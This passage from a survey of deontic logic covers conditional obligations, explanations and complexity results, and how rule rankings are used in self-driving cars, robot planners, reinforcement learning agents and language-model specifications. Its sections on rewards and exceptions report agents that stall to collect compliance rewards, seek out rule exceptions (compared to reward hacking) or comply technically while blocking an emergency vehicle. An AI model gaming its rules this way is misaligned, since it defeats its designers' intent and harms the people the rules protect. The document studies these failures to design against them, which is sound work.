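These sentences have the same structure as Chisholm's puzzle. Benzmüller and colleagues wrote them with quantifiers over people and data, so that the rules apply to any European's data. In SDL, Nitpick found no model, and a prover derived a contradiction within a few milliseconds. Since everything follows from a contradiction, the prover also derived an obligation to kill someone named Mary. The contradiction does not arise in E.

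But the rules can be consistent without determining what the company should do. In *Deontic Explanations in Åqvist's Systems*, Ciabattoni, Istenič Urh and Parent return to the example and formalize the fourth sentence in two ways. If it is merely true that the company processed the data unlawfully, no unconditional duty to erase them follows, because factual detachment fails. If it is settled that it did, duties to erase the data and not to erase them both follow, which is a contradiction in F and G. In E the premises still have a model, but every unconditional obligation follows from them, as with the valve.

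### Explaining an obligation

To avoid both results, Ciabattoni and colleagues add a kind of obligation tied to the fact that triggers it. B is obligatory because of A if O(B/A) holds, A is true but could have been false, and B can be either done or not done when A is true. The company then has a duty to erase the data because it processed them unlawfully. This does not contradict the general duty not to erase them, which holds when nothing is known about the situation. Because B must be avoidable, O(A/A) does not turn every fact into a duty.

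Ciabattoni and colleagues then define what an agent ought to do at the moment of decision. They leave out anything the premises already settle, and they let a permission based on a more specific fact cancel a duty. Before any breach, the company ought to process the data lawfully and not erase them. After the breach, its only duty is to erase them.

A *minimal explanation* of a duty is a set of rules and facts that implies the duty and contains nothing superfluous. For example, the duty to erase the data follows from the rule about unlawful processing, the fact that unlawful processing occurred, and the premises about what is possible. If a duty has several minimal explanations, its complete explanation is their disjunction. Someone who finds an unwanted duty can use these explanations to see which rules to change.

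A *contrastive explanation* identifies the fact that makes the difference between two results. In a simplified Austrian traffic rule, vehicles longer than 12 meters must not be driven, unless aerodynamic devices put them over the limit by at most 500 millimeters. If a driver asks why a 12.4-meter vehicle must not be driven, the explanation is that it is over 12 meters long, as opposed to being slightly over 12 meters because of such devices.

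The method can reveal conflicts too. Suppose drivers must use low-beam headlights, fog lights or both in poor visibility, but only low-beam headlights in a tunnel. A driver in a tunnel with poor visibility whose low-beam headlights do not work ought to use at least one kind of light but ought not to use fog lights, and cannot fulfil both duties. Ciabattoni and colleagues find this conflict in G but not in F, because they use rational monotony to extend the duty to use lights to drivers without low-beam headlights. But their definition already yields that duty in F, since it requires only that some condition triggering the duty is true, and poor visibility is such a condition.

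If two conflicting rules have different conditions and both conditions are true, as with high pressure and ice, the method outputs both duties. If two rules conflict under the same condition in E, it outputs neither, so a rule-writer who looks only at the resulting duties will miss the most direct kind of conflict.

### Reading the model that comes back

Parent and Benzmüller's test of the mere addition paradox shows that a result can depend on unstated premises. Under both the optimal reading and Lewis's rule, the paradox's three judgments (A+ is at least as good as A, B is better than A+, and A is better than B) contradicted a transitive ordering of worlds but not a quasi-transitive or acyclic one.

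Without any condition on the ordering, Nitpick found a model with three worlds, one of which counts as both A and A+. This was possible because the input did not specify that A and A+ are different populations. The rule set is still consistent when they are kept distinct, since there is also a model with a separate world for each population.

Another missing premise does affect one of the verdicts. Suppose each population corresponds to exactly one world and the ordering is reflexive. Then the A world is strictly better than the B world, which is strictly better than the A+ world. By quasi-transitivity, the A world is strictly better than the A+ world, which contradicts the first judgment. So quasi-transitivity avoids the paradox only if at least one population covers several worlds. This is reasonable if "population A" is a description that leaves other facts open, but not if it stands for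 one complete outcome. Acyclicity avoids the paradox in either case.

Nitpick returns finite models, so it can't find the infinite ones that a transitive ordering allows under the maximal reading. If a model finder returns nothing, the rule-writer needs to prove a contradiction before concluding that the rules are inconsistent.

### Proof search that returns a countermodel

E also has a procedure that always ends with either a proof or a countermodel. In *Dyadic Obligations*, Ciabattoni and colleagues use *hypersequents* for this. A sequent is a pair of lists of formulas, and means that if every formula in the left list is true, at least one in the right list is true. A hypersequent is several sequents side by side.

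The search starts from the formula to be proved and breaks it into its parts. A branch succeeds when the same basic sentence appears on both sides of one sequent, and fails if no rule can add anything new before that happens. Each sequent in the failed branch's last hypersequent then describes one world of a countermodel, where everything on the left is true and everything on the right is false. The search must end because only parts of the original formula can appear, apart from a special symbol that records what is true in all better worlds.

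Ciabattoni and colleagues apply the procedure to the gentle murder. They put the rules and the fact that Smith kills on the left and a contradiction on the right. The search for a proof fails and leaves two sequents, which describe a world with a gentle murder and a better world with no murder, so the rules are consistent. A second search tests whether an obligation to kill follows once the ban on killing is removed. It also fails and gives a model of two worlds, neither better than the other. The second test is needed because knowing that the full set is consistent does not show what follows from part of it.

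### How long the checks take

How fast the running time grows with the length of a formula depends on the logic. The table covers the problem of deciding whether a formula is valid. The question of whether something follows from a finite set of rules can be reduced to this problem.

| Logic | Difficulty of deciding validity |
|---|---|
| E, F, F with cautious monotony, G | co-NP-complete |
| Permission lists, same list in all states | PSPACE-complete |
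| Permission lists that can differ between states | EXPTIME-hard |

A co-NP-complete problem is as hard as deciding whether a formula of propositional logic is a tautology. No known method is fast in every case, but if a formula is not valid, there is a small countermodel that a computer can check quickly. Rozplokhas proved that deciding validity is co-NP-complete for all four of Åqvist's systems in the table, including F, for which the problem had been open. The number of worlds needed in a countermodel grows at most with the square of the formula's length.

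Rozplokhas also shows how to encode the problem for a SAT solver, a program that looks for truth values making a propositional formula true. One set of variables records which worlds are at least as good as which others, and another which formulas are true in each world. If the solver finds such values, they describe a countermodel. Rozplokhas gives no running times, but the construction allows a rough estimate. For F with cautious monotony, each statement that must be false needs at most one world of its own and a chain of better worlds no longer than the number of different conditions.

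Checking whether a conditional obligation follows from 100 rules with 100 different conditions never requires more than about 200 worlds. Requiring transitivity for every three worlds takes about 8.5 million short clauses, which is a lot, but a modern solver may be able to handle them. If the rule-writer adds a premise that each of the 100 conditions is possible, the bound rises to over 10,000 worlds and a trillion clauses. In G, an older construction by Friedman and Halpern needs only about one world for each conditional statement, so about 200 worlds are still enough.

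In practice, one would start with two or three worlds and add more only if the solver finds no model. Under the optimal reading, for example, Nitpick's models of the three judgments about populations had only three or four worlds. The large bound is needed only to prove that no model exists.

PSPACE-complete problems can be solved with a modest amount of memory but are probably harder than those in co-NP. Checking rules with permission lists belongs to this class because statements about what is on the list can force many worlds to be incomparable. Ciabattoni and colleagues construct formulas whose models must contain a complete binary tree. With 20 levels of branching, such a tree ends in more than a million different worlds. But any series of better and better worlds stays short, so they can translate the problem into a propositional formula with quantifiers over truth values, for which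 specialized solvers exist. They give no timings.

If the permission list can differ between states, the problem is EXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the length of the formula. Its exact complexity is still unknown. A designer would need lists that vary to express permissions about permissions, such as a rule that allows a city to let robots cross on orange. A designer who doesn't need such rules is better off with one list for all states.

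These results concern premises that leave the rest of the list open. If the list is complete, finding one maximal world in a given situation is much easier. The program starts with any world that fits the situation, then repeatedly uses a SAT solver to look for another that satisfies all the same entries and at least one more. With 100 entries, it needs at most 101 such calls. However, treating the list as complete allowed the traffic-light robot to cross on red.

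Checking for conflicting duties takes equally little computation. For 100 rules in one situation, 100 checks show which rules an agent could obey separately, and one more shows whether it could obey them all together. Choosing which situations to check is harder. There are 4,950 ways to choose two of the 100 rules and make their conditions true at once, and 161,700 ways to do so with three. A computer can check all of these, but not every combination of conditions, so it may miss conflicts that arise only when many rules apply at once.

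## Rule sets for robots, vehicles and language-model agents

Engineers who build self-driving cars already compute a betterness ordering from a list of rules. They use it to choose a path through traffic, but do not derive obligations or permissions from it. Researchers who train learning agents, or who plan a robot's movements under legal rules, mostly start from other logics, but their agents often still need a ranking at the last step, when no option satisfies every rule.

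### Rulebooks for self-driving cars

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the method that the company nuTonomy used in its cars. Each rule gives every possible trajectory a violation score, which is zero if the trajectory complies fully. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds the car spends above 45 km/h. A rule against hitting people might measure the kinetic energy that a crash transfers to human bodies. A *rulebook* is a finite set of such rules with a priority relation, which may leave some rules unranked against each other.

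One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule that the first violates more than the second, there is a more important rule that the first violates less. If no rule has priority over another and every score is 0 or 1, this is Kratzer's comparison by inclusion. The ordering is always reflexive and transitive but need not be total.

Rulebooks are much more compact than van Benthem and colleagues' priority sequences. To rank ten independent rules, a rulebook needs only the rules and their order, while a priority sequence can need 1,023 nested conditions.

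In one of Censi and colleagues' examples, an obstacle stands in the car's lane. Getting past it is the most important rule, and keeping the path short is the least important. Staying in the lane and keeping a safe distance from the obstacle rank between them, and neither has priority over the other.

| Trajectory | Blocked | Leaves its lane | Too close to the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: drive up to the obstacle | yes | no | yes |
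| b: squeeze past | no | no | yes |
| c: cross the lane boundary | no | yes | no |
| d: cross it and take a longer path | no | yes | no |

Trajectory b is better than a, and c is better than d, but b and c are incomparable. So b and c are maximal but not optimal. On the maximal reading, the car must get past the obstacle and may either stay in its lane or leave it. Censi and colleagues welcome this result because it leaves the choice to whoever builds the car.

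A rulebook also needs no special treatment when every option breaks a rule. Censi and colleagues use no concept of infeasibility, so the planner takes the best available trajectory, just as best-world semantics selects the best remaining worlds after a violation.

Rulebooks can change in three ways: adding a priority between two rules, merging equally important rules into one score, and adding a new rule below all the others. There is a proof that none of these changes reverses an existing comparison. The third would have helped the mayor, whose unranked list of rules about dogs made dogs permissible once she added "there must be a fence". If she places the new rule below the other three, a house with neither a dog nor a fence is still better than any other.

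The order of the rules can determine which vehicle a car hits. In one test, the planner of a research car registers two oncoming vehicles as suddenly appearing about 12 meters ahead, one in each lane. At 9.5 meters per second, the car cannot stop in time. If the rulebook treats all collisions alike, the car swerves and hits the vehicle in the opposite lane, because swerving leaves more distance for braking. If the rulebook ranks collisions for which the car is at fault as worse, the car stays in its lane and hits the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed than if it had swerved. The formalism can implement either policy equally well. Censi and colleagues think such priorities should come from public regulation, not from engineers.

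### Filling in the missing priorities

A planner must return one trajectory, so in practice developers add priorities until the ranking is total. Later work often starts with a total ranking. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) puts the rules in a single sequence, and a trajectory that breaks only the least important rule has the second-highest rank. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) allows rules of equal priority but compares their violation scores, so it can rank any two trajectories.

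This removes the distinction between incomparable and equally good options, so the planner does not need the weaker logics that allow incomplete rankings. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that a partial priority relation can express more than either weights or a strict sequence. That expressiveness is useful while people are writing the rules, but it is lost before the car drives.

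*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) keeps the partial ranking in its problem definition. A policy is optimal if no other policy is strictly better, which is the maximal reading. The algorithm then completes the ranking of the rules. This is safe because any policy that is best under the completed ranking is also maximal under the original one.

Each rule also has a measure of risk, which can be the average, the worst case, or the average over the worst few percent of outcomes. Only risk above the rule's acceptable level counts as a violation. This partly solves a problem with strict rankings, in which a one-in-a-billion difference in the probability of harm can override everything else. If the acceptable probability of a collision is one in a million, two policies that both stay below it tie on that rule, and the choice between them can depend on a less important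 rule, such as keeping a three-second gap. Above the acceptable level, however, the smallest difference still overrides all the lower rules.

Wongpiromsarn also proves that an optimal policy exists if the set of policies is closed and bounded and the risks change gradually as the policy changes. Logicians usually guarantee a best option by adopting the limit assumption without proof. Finding the optimal policy is harder than proving it exists. The algorithm divides the set of policies into boxes, discards boxes that cannot contain the optimal policy, and splits the rest. If it has to stop early, it reports for each rule how far the chosen policy's risk could be from the best achievable risk.

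### Strict priorities and weights

A car may have only a tenth of a second to decide, so it is difficult to solve a separate problem for each priority level. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues therefore turn the priorities into weights in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026). Their controller squares the violations and multiplies them by 100 million for safety, 100,000 for traffic regulations, 100 for comfort and 1 for efficiency, then looks for the plan with the lowest total. The median solving time was 28 milliseconds.

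With weights, a large enough gain in comfort can outweigh a small loss of safety. Coming one millimeter too close to the edge of the road carries the same penalty as braking 1 m/s² harder than the comfort limit. A strict ranking would require the uncomfortable braking, and few passengers would object to accepting the extra millimeter instead. But with weights, a higher-ranked rule usually prevails over a lower-ranked one, not always.

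Hajieghrary and colleagues then tested whether the priorities make any difference by running the controller in 150 simulated scenes built from recorded traffic and comparing it with a replay of the human driver's path.

| Weights | Compliance with safety and traffic rules, compared with the human driver |
|---|---|
| Separate weights for the four levels | 0.04 percentage points lower |
| The same medium weight for all | 0.91 points lower |
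| The same very high weight for all | 1.03 points lower |

Raising all the weights did not help, so the benefit seems to come from the order of the rules rather than from harsher penalties. The benefit is small, though, and the 95% confidence interval for the first figure, from 1.07 points lower to 0.52 points higher, includes the result for equal medium weights. Overall compliance fell from 93.4% to 91.7% with equal medium weights, but part of that drop comes from two rules that measure only how closely the car follows the human driver's path.

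### Whether people agree with the ranking

In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) made the most direct check of a rulebook against human judgment. They collected 19 driving rules, which can be ordered in more than 10³⁵ ways, so they sorted the rules into seven groups and ranked the groups. For the human judgments, they used a public dataset in which people had compared pairs of trajectories in 92 scenes. The dataset did not suit the rules about progress and comfort, so they left those rules out.

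The rulebook's ranking matched people's preferred trajectory in 80.9% of cases. An earlier rulebook scored 78.4%, and a machine-learning model trained on such judgments scored 82.3%. No method could come close to 100%, because the typical participant agreed with the majority only about 84% of the time. So a ranking a few engineers wrote by hand predicts human preferences nearly as well as a trained model, and it is easier to inspect.

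Agreement rose to 86% when an algorithm could reorder the groups below safety separately for each scene. The algorithm chose each order to fit people's answers, so 86% is not a reliable estimate of agreement in new scenes. Still, the result suggests that no single ranking suits every context. In one scene, pedestrians walk up close to the car. The default rulebook favors swerving to keep its distance, but most people wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem.

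Rulebooks have no entries for permissions, but Chang and colleagues also represent some permissions by changing priorities. To let an ambulance drive against the traffic, they suggest placing progress above the rules of the road. If driving against the traffic is the only way to reach the destination in time, the new ranking makes it obligatory, much as the permission-list robot had a duty to cross on green.

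A ranking is also useful for comparing systems that all break rules. Chang and colleagues searched for failures of two driving programs in near-accident scenes without pedestrians or cyclists. One program broke at least one rule in 99.3% of runs and the other in 96.5%, so a pass-or-fail test hardly separates them. With more important rules weighted more heavily, the average violation was 0.470 for the first program and 0.252 for the second, on a scale from 0 to 1.

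### Rewards that teach an agent to stall

A car with a rulebook compares trajectories before it acts. A reinforcement learning agent learns from rewards, so a designer has to express the rules as rewards. The *restraining bolt*, a method that Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues named after a device that controls droids in *Star Wars*, gives the agent an extra reward whenever it satisfies a rule.

AIhub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) explains how rewarding an agent for compliance can fail with conditional rules. (MORL is multi-objective reinforcement learning.) "If pedestrians are at the crossing, stop" is automatically true when there are no pedestrians, so the agent also earns the reward on an empty road. It may then learn to delay its task to collect more of these rewards. The same feature of the material conditional made SDL's conditional duties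 empty.

Choosing a smaller reward may not help. Suppose a delivery robot gains 2 points by driving past waiting pedestrians and loses half a point for each moment of delay. It will stop for the pedestrians only if the reward is above 2, but then it also gains points for every moment it waits on an empty road. Emery Neufeld, Agata Ciabattoni and Radu Florin Tulcan, who developed the approach that AIhub describes, showed that in some settings the agent either ignores the rules or stalls, whatever rewards the designer chooses.

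Their *normative restraining bolt* uses penalties for violations instead. With a penalty of 3 points, the delivery robot stops for pedestrians and gains nothing by waiting on an empty road. Separate penalties can also represent contrary-to-duty obligations, because an agent that breaks both the original rule and the fallback incurs both penalties.

At first, designers had to find suitable penalties by trial and error. In a newer version, they rank the rules, and an algorithm calculates penalties large enough to enforce that ranking. If the agent learns the best possible behavior, it violates the rules as little as possible and gives priority to the highest-ranked ones. Unlike Hajieghrary and colleagues' weights, these penalties are meant to reproduce a strict ranking. The guarantee depends on how well the agent has learned, and it is hard to ensure that an agent learns well enough outside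 small environments.

The developers tested the method in a simple grid world, where an agent collects resources. The agent must avoid dangerous areas and reach a market by a deadline, and the deadline has priority. It entered a dangerous area once because it could not reach the market otherwise. Later it avoided a second one, even though crossing it would have yielded more resources.

### Agents that seek out exceptions

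Penalties stop an agent from gaining by idling, but it can still look for situations where a rule does not apply. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this *norm avoidance* and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward without doing what the designer wanted. The tests vary whether the agent or something else causes the exception, and whether the agent can reach the goal while fully complying with the rules.

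The etiquette rules show why a betterness ordering may not stop an agent from bringing about an exception to escape a rule. A guest who prefers eating with their fingers can order asparagus. In Delgrande's and Parent's systems, eating asparagus with your fingers breaks no rule that counts, so the ranking doesn't discourage ordering it for that purpose. Plain inclusion does, but only by forbidding asparagus altogether, even to guests who simply like it. The designer has to decide for each exception whether the agent may bring it about.

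The thesis covers norm avoidance, but more of it is about π-NoCCHIO, a system in which a set of advisors guides a learning agent as Jiminy Cricket guides Pinocchio. The advisors represent parties such as the user, the manufacturer and the police. Each can argue for or against applying a rule in the current situation, and arguments can defeat one another. A reasoning program works out which arguments survive and therefore which rules apply, and the agent learns from its violations of those rules. Alcaraz evaluated the system with simulated taxis.

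π-NoCCHIO uses arguments to decide which exceptions apply before it compares any outcomes. Someone still has to supply these arguments, including those for exceptions to exceptions. Writing them by hand becomes difficult as the number of rules grows, so Alcaraz also developed an algorithm that extracts them from data.

### Legal rules for a robot arm

The simplest way to make a planner obey legal rules is to remove illegal options. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a planner that looks up the traffic rules for the current scene and disables maneuvers that would break them, such as overtaking in a no-passing zone. This requires no ranking, but the planner has no options left if every maneuver breaks a rule.

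*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) uses a richer logic, defeasible deontic logic. In this logic, a rule's conclusion stands unless a conflicting rule that applies has priority. An obligation can also have a list of fallbacks, for example "do not enter the center cell; if you are in it, leave". Each fallback becomes an actual duty once the agent has broken the duty before it. The logic therefore has the factual detachment that best-world semantics lacks.

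One experiment tested a dozen rules on a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells. The cube must not enter the center cell unless a sign is green, and the sign turns green only after the cube has visited a check-in cell without having crossed the center. Here the robot is supposed to turn the sign green so that the exception applies, much as an employee scans a key card to open a door. The robot chooses its moves using a learned model that predicts their effects from camera images.

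Waldner and colleagues include a rule that halts the robot when its orders contradict each other. When the sign is red, the cube is required both to be in the center cell and to stay out of it. In this logic, whatever is obligatory is also permitted, so both are permitted, and the rule forbids the robot to move whenever that happens. Best-world semantics with maximal worlds can treat the same two orders as a free choice. However, the rule would also halt the robot when there is a real choice, for example if a legislator explicitly permitted both entering the cell and staying out.

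Each version of the planner made 400 runs. The version that ignored the law almost always reached the goal but obeyed the law in only about 11% of runs. The version that discarded moves it predicted would be illegal obeyed the law in 64.7% of runs and reached the goal in 66.2%. A third version, which instead applied a fixed penalty for each violation, reached the goal in 95.8% of runs but kept the cube out of the center cell in fewer than half.

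Most of the remaining violations came from errors in perception and prediction. With perfect information about the cube's position, the law-abiding version obeyed in 93% of runs. With the learned model, the duty to leave the center cell arose 129 times, and in 68 of those cases the cube was not there. Adding a four-centimeter safety margin around the cube raised compliance from 64.7% to 88.7%. The logic took about 17 milliseconds per decision, while the planner took 12.5 seconds per move.

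The interpretation of the rule mattered as much as the robot's vision. Waldner and colleagues scored the same runs under different readings of "the cube must stay out of the center cell". The law-abiding version complied in 65.5% of runs if no part of the cube could cross the cell at any time, and in 97.8% if only the cube's midpoint counted, and only when the cube was at rest. Similarly, when Chang and colleagues required only the center of the car, instead of the whole car, to be on the correct side of the road, their rulebook ranked 69 pairs of trajectories differently. No deontic logic can settle what counts as fulfilling a duty in such cases.

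### Constraints, weights and beliefs

*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* represents norms as constraints in answer set programming. This translation loses two distinctions that the ranking-based systems keep. First, "it ought to be that if A, then B" and "if A, then B ought to be" become the same constraint, although the choice between them determines which version of Chisholm's puzzle results. Second, a permission becomes almost a duty, as in the permission-list system but for a different reason. Its constraint excludes every model in which the permitted act provably does not happen, so a program that contains both a permission to smoke and the fact that you don't smoke has no model.

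*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* ("doxastic" means concerned with belief) avoids betterness orderings, partly because they make factual detachment difficult. The designer writes conditional norms, and a norm creates an actual duty whenever its condition is true. Duties concern only simple acts, so the logic cannot express "mail it or burn it" as a duty, and Ross's paradox does not arise.

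The logic tolerates contradictory duties, but these don't determine what an agent should do, so each norm also has a weight. The agent chooses the decision whose violated norms have the lowest total weight. These totals give a betterness ordering on decisions.

The main example is a car with an emergency vehicle behind it. Failing to move right for the emergency vehicle carries a penalty of 1, and moving right when a cyclist is there carries a penalty of 2. If the car cannot tell whether a cyclist is there, it assumes the worst case for each decision. The worst-case penalty is 2 for moving right and 1 for staying, so the car stays. If there is no cyclist, it would have been better to move.

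The paper recommends writing norms about the agent's beliefs instead. One norm would be "move right if you believe an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist", and the other "do not move right if you cannot rule out a cyclist". The two norms never apply together, so their relative weights no longer matter. If the agent's beliefs are also true, the best decision given those beliefs is the best one given the facts. A standard optimization program can then find that decision, although the authors have not yet implemented this.

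Under the reworded norms, a car that never checks for cyclists complies fully by staying where it is and blocking the emergency vehicle, because it can never rule out a cyclist. To prevent this, the designer needs another norm that requires the car to check.

### Prose specifications for language models

Developers of language models usually write their rules in prose. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. The developer writes a list of principles, often called a constitution or model specification. During training, people or other AI systems score the model's outputs against these principles, and the developer adjusts the model to produce outputs that score better. Some models also consult the specification before they answer.

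Evaluations of this kind often compare outputs as better or worse, but they do not provide a ranking of possible worlds that a person could inspect or a program could use to derive permissions. The model has to infer what the prose permits. Sentences such as "you may do A or B" therefore need care, because the language models that Ozeki and colleagues tested tended to accept two patterns of inference that together make everything permitted.

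Kolt and colleagues suggest handling gaps and ambiguities in rules as lawyers do. A model could reason from earlier decisions, follow established rules for reading legal texts, or interpret a rule by its purpose. These methods apply before any betterness ordering, because a program can compute a ranking only after someone has decided what the rules mean. Lawyers also have ways to decide which of two conflicting rules prevails, and a designer could record such a decision as a priority in a rulebook.

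Language models can also help other systems use written rules. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* describes an experimental driving system that retrieves the relevant traffic law and has a language model interpret it for the planner, for example when a school bus is flashing its lights. Chang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn real collision reports into simulation programs. Each took about 30 seconds and usually needed only minor corrections. An engineer can check such a program by watching the simulated crash and comparing it with the report. A translated rule is harder to check because an error may go unnoticed until an unusual case arises.

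### From small examples to real rule sets

| Work | Number of rules | Setting | How it settles conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censi and colleagues | about 15 in nuTonomy's cars, up to 4 in the published tests | planner of a research car | priorities, completed by developers |
| Chang and colleagues | 19 | 92 scenes with human judgments, 227 simulated scenarios | ranked groups of rules |
| Hajieghrary and colleagues | 9 families of rules in the controller, 25 rules in the evaluation | 150 simulated scenes from recorded traffic | weights |
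| Ranked restraining bolts (AIhub) | 2 in the example of a conflict | grid world | ranked rules, turned into penalties |
| Waldner and colleagues | 12 | simulated robot arm | priorities between particular rules |
| *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* | 2 | worked example | weights |

The most realistic tests of betterness orderings have been in driving, where engineers applied them to recorded traffic and used them in real cars. Even these rule sets cover only part of the law. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, down to "do not scare farm animals", would take about 200 rules in about a dozen ranked groups.

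The driving systems also use only a small part of what deontic logicians study. They need the best available trajectory, which any ranking provides, but not a list of permitted acts. Permissions and exceptions matter more in Waldner and colleagues' experiment, where the robot must gain permission before it enters a cell. But that experiment uses a rule-based logic, and its rule set is small enough for one person to check by hand.

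The experiments with cars and the robot arm measure how well a system follows its rules, or how often people agree with a ranking. They do not test whether a betterness ordering helps people write consistent rules. To test this, one could give two groups of rule-writers the same policy to formalize, let one group check its work with a tool such as LogiKEy, and count the conflicts and unintended permissions that remain in each group's rules. The policy would need to be long, with many exceptions, because people can find the conflicts in a dozen rules without a computer.
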